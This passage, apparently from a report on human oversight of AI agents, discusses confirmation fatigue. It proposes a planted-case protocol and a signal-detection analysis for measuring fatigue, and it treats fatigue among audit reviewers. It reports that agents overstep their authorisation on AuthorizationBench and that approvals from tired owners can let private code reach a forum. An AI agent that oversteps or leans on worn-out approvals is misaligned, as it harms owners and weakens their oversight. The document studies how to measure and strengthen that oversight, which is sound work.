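The evidence that agents should consult their principals has a related gap. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the simulated user before finishing. The odds of overstepping were still 40% lower in those runs after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software around it, the reasoning effort and the subject of the task. But that adjustment can't remove every difference between runs in which an agent consulted the user and runs in which it didn't.

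The simulated user, however, follows a near-fixed script and answers the last question as reliably as the first. Zhang and colleagues say that this setup leaves out confirmation fatigue, among other things, and that studies with real principals are needed before concluding that asking prevents oversteps.

Fatigue could make an agent look better on this kind of benchmark. If a tired owner approves a forum post that she would have refused in the morning, the agent has her permission, so the benchmark doesn't count the post as an overstep. Her private code still ends up on the forum. An auditor should therefore separately record approvals that the owner would withdraw on a careful second reading.

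More questions can also lead to fewer good decisions. Suppose 10 of a shop owner's instructions this week are unsound. One agent asks her 50 questions, which cover all 10, but she reads them so quickly that she catches only 30% of the problems, or 3. Another agent asks only about the 12 instructions it finds most doubtful. These include 7 of the unsound ones, and she catches 80% of those, or between 5 and 6. As this invented example shows, a decision rule that treats every question as an equal burden can lead an agent to ask too many.

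Sending each question to a suitable person may also help. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 studies of drug alerts and compared several alternatives to the usual pop-up. Only tailoring alerts to clinical roles, for example by sending some to pharmacists, appeared to make prescribers accept more of them. This evidence is weak because the studies measured acceptance in incompatible ways. An agent could similarly ask the owner about prices and her warehouse manager about deliveries.

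### A protocol for measuring fatigue

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) lists the untested hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. An auditor could test this by combining Ray and colleagues' definition with planted cases like Anthropic's. The steps below are a proposal, and no published study of agents appears to have carried out all of them.

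1. Establish a baseline. Measure how often people respond correctly in their first days with the agent, before requests have piled up, and once the novelty has worn off enough for them to know how the software works.
2. Plant cases with known answers at a low rate, perhaps one in 100 requests. Some should be harmful, and some should look odd but be sound, so that a person who refuses everything strange does not score well. The software must make sure that approving a harmful one has no effect.
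3. Place the planted cases at random positions, and record each answer with the type of request, its position in the session and the number of weeks since the person started.
4. Randomly assign people to receive many requests or few, with the same planted cases in both groups.
5. Continue long enough to see whether any fall lasts. One bad afternoon during a product launch is not fatigue in the sense that Ray and colleagues propose.

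People should agree beforehand to receive some test requests, without knowing when. The auditor should wait until the end to tell them which ones they missed, because immediate feedback would make them more careful.

The fourth step tests for overload. If people who receive more requests catch fewer planted cases, the number of requests is the cause, because that number was assigned at random. To test for desensitisation, the auditor can hold the number of requests steady for several months and then change how they look. If people catch fewer planted cases over those months and then recover after the change, that would suggest they had grown used to the old design.

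If harmful cases are planted rarely, the study has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct refusals from 80% to 60%, an auditor needs about 80 planted harmful cases early in people's sessions and another 80 late. At one harmful case per 100 requests, that is 16,000 requests, or 400 each for 40 people. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the number needed would be higher. A developer could run a study of this size, but it would be too large for a single shop.

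### Telling fatigue from justified trust

A person who checks an agent less often may be worn out, or may have learned that it seldom makes mistakes. One way to separate the two comes from signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a person refuses and $F$ the share of sound requests that she refuses. Her ability to tell them apart is

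$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that she distinguishes the two kinds of request better, whatever her general willingness to refuse.

| | Harmful requests refused | Sound requests refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Later, if she demands more evidence before refusing | 60% | 3% | 2.1 |
| Later, if she attends less | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |

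In both later cases, she misses twice as many harmful requests as in the first week. If $d'$ has stayed at 2.1, she can still tell the requests apart as well as before but gives the agent more benefit of the doubt, which is reasonable if harmful requests have become rarer. A fall to 1.5 means she has become worse at telling them apart.

The measure is not decisive, because someone with good reason to trust an agent may read its requests less closely, which will also lower her $d'$. The auditor can learn more by changing that person's situation.

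| Change | If she is fatigued | If she trusts the agent for good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the number of requests | She catches more planted cases | Little changes |
| Give her a few days off | She catches more on her return | Little changes |
| Replace the agent with an unfamiliar one | Little changes | She checks more closely |
| Plant cases in work the agent often gets wrong | She misses them as often as others | She still catches most of them |

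These are predictions, and one person may show both patterns. An agent's novelty could also hold her attention for a few days, so the auditor should keep measuring after that.

Whether the owner's trust is justified depends on the agent's record. To check this, the auditor can have fresh reviewers read a random sample of the agent's requests without time pressure and count how many were harmful. Less checking may be sensible if the share has fallen from 5% to 0.5%, but if it is still 5%, the owner's trust is misplaced, even if it is sincere. The study of code reviewers did not include such a count.

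Auditors need to observe what people do with an agent, because trust ratings don't reliably show how often people check its work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants rated their trust in an AI system and chose whether to delegate fully, check its work or reject its help. Even in trials with high trust, they chose to check or reject 79.3% of the time.

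### Fatigue among the audit's own reviewers

Experts who judge overrides read long lists of similar cases, and their fatigue can change an audit's results. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 overrides by one agent and then 100 by another, and each agent has made 20 unwarranted ones. If she recognises 90% of them in the first half and 60% in the second, she will report 18 for the first agent and 12 for the second. The second agent will appear to have made a third fewer unwarranted overrides because she read its cases last. Mixing the two agents' cases in random order removes this advantage, although she will still miss some unwarranted overrides.

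To measure how much reviewers' accuracy declines as they tire, the auditor can add cases that a panel has already settled after careful discussion. Half the reviewers should see each of these cases early and half late, so that a difference between early and late verdicts can't come from the case itself. The added cases should be about as hard as the rest and include both warranted and unwarranted overrides.

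High agreement between reviewers does not rule out fatigue, because two tired people who call nearly every override warranted will agree nearly every time. Giving them the same cases in opposite orders helps detect fatigue, since each reviewer is fresh for the cases the other reads when tired. If their disagreements cluster at the two ends of the list, and the more lenient reviewer is the one who reached the case later, that is a sign of fatigue, and the auditor can send those cases to someone else.

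Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. A long run doesn't prove that a reviewer is fatigued, because if 97% of cases deserve approval, even a perfect reviewer has about a 22% chance of approving the next 50 in a row.
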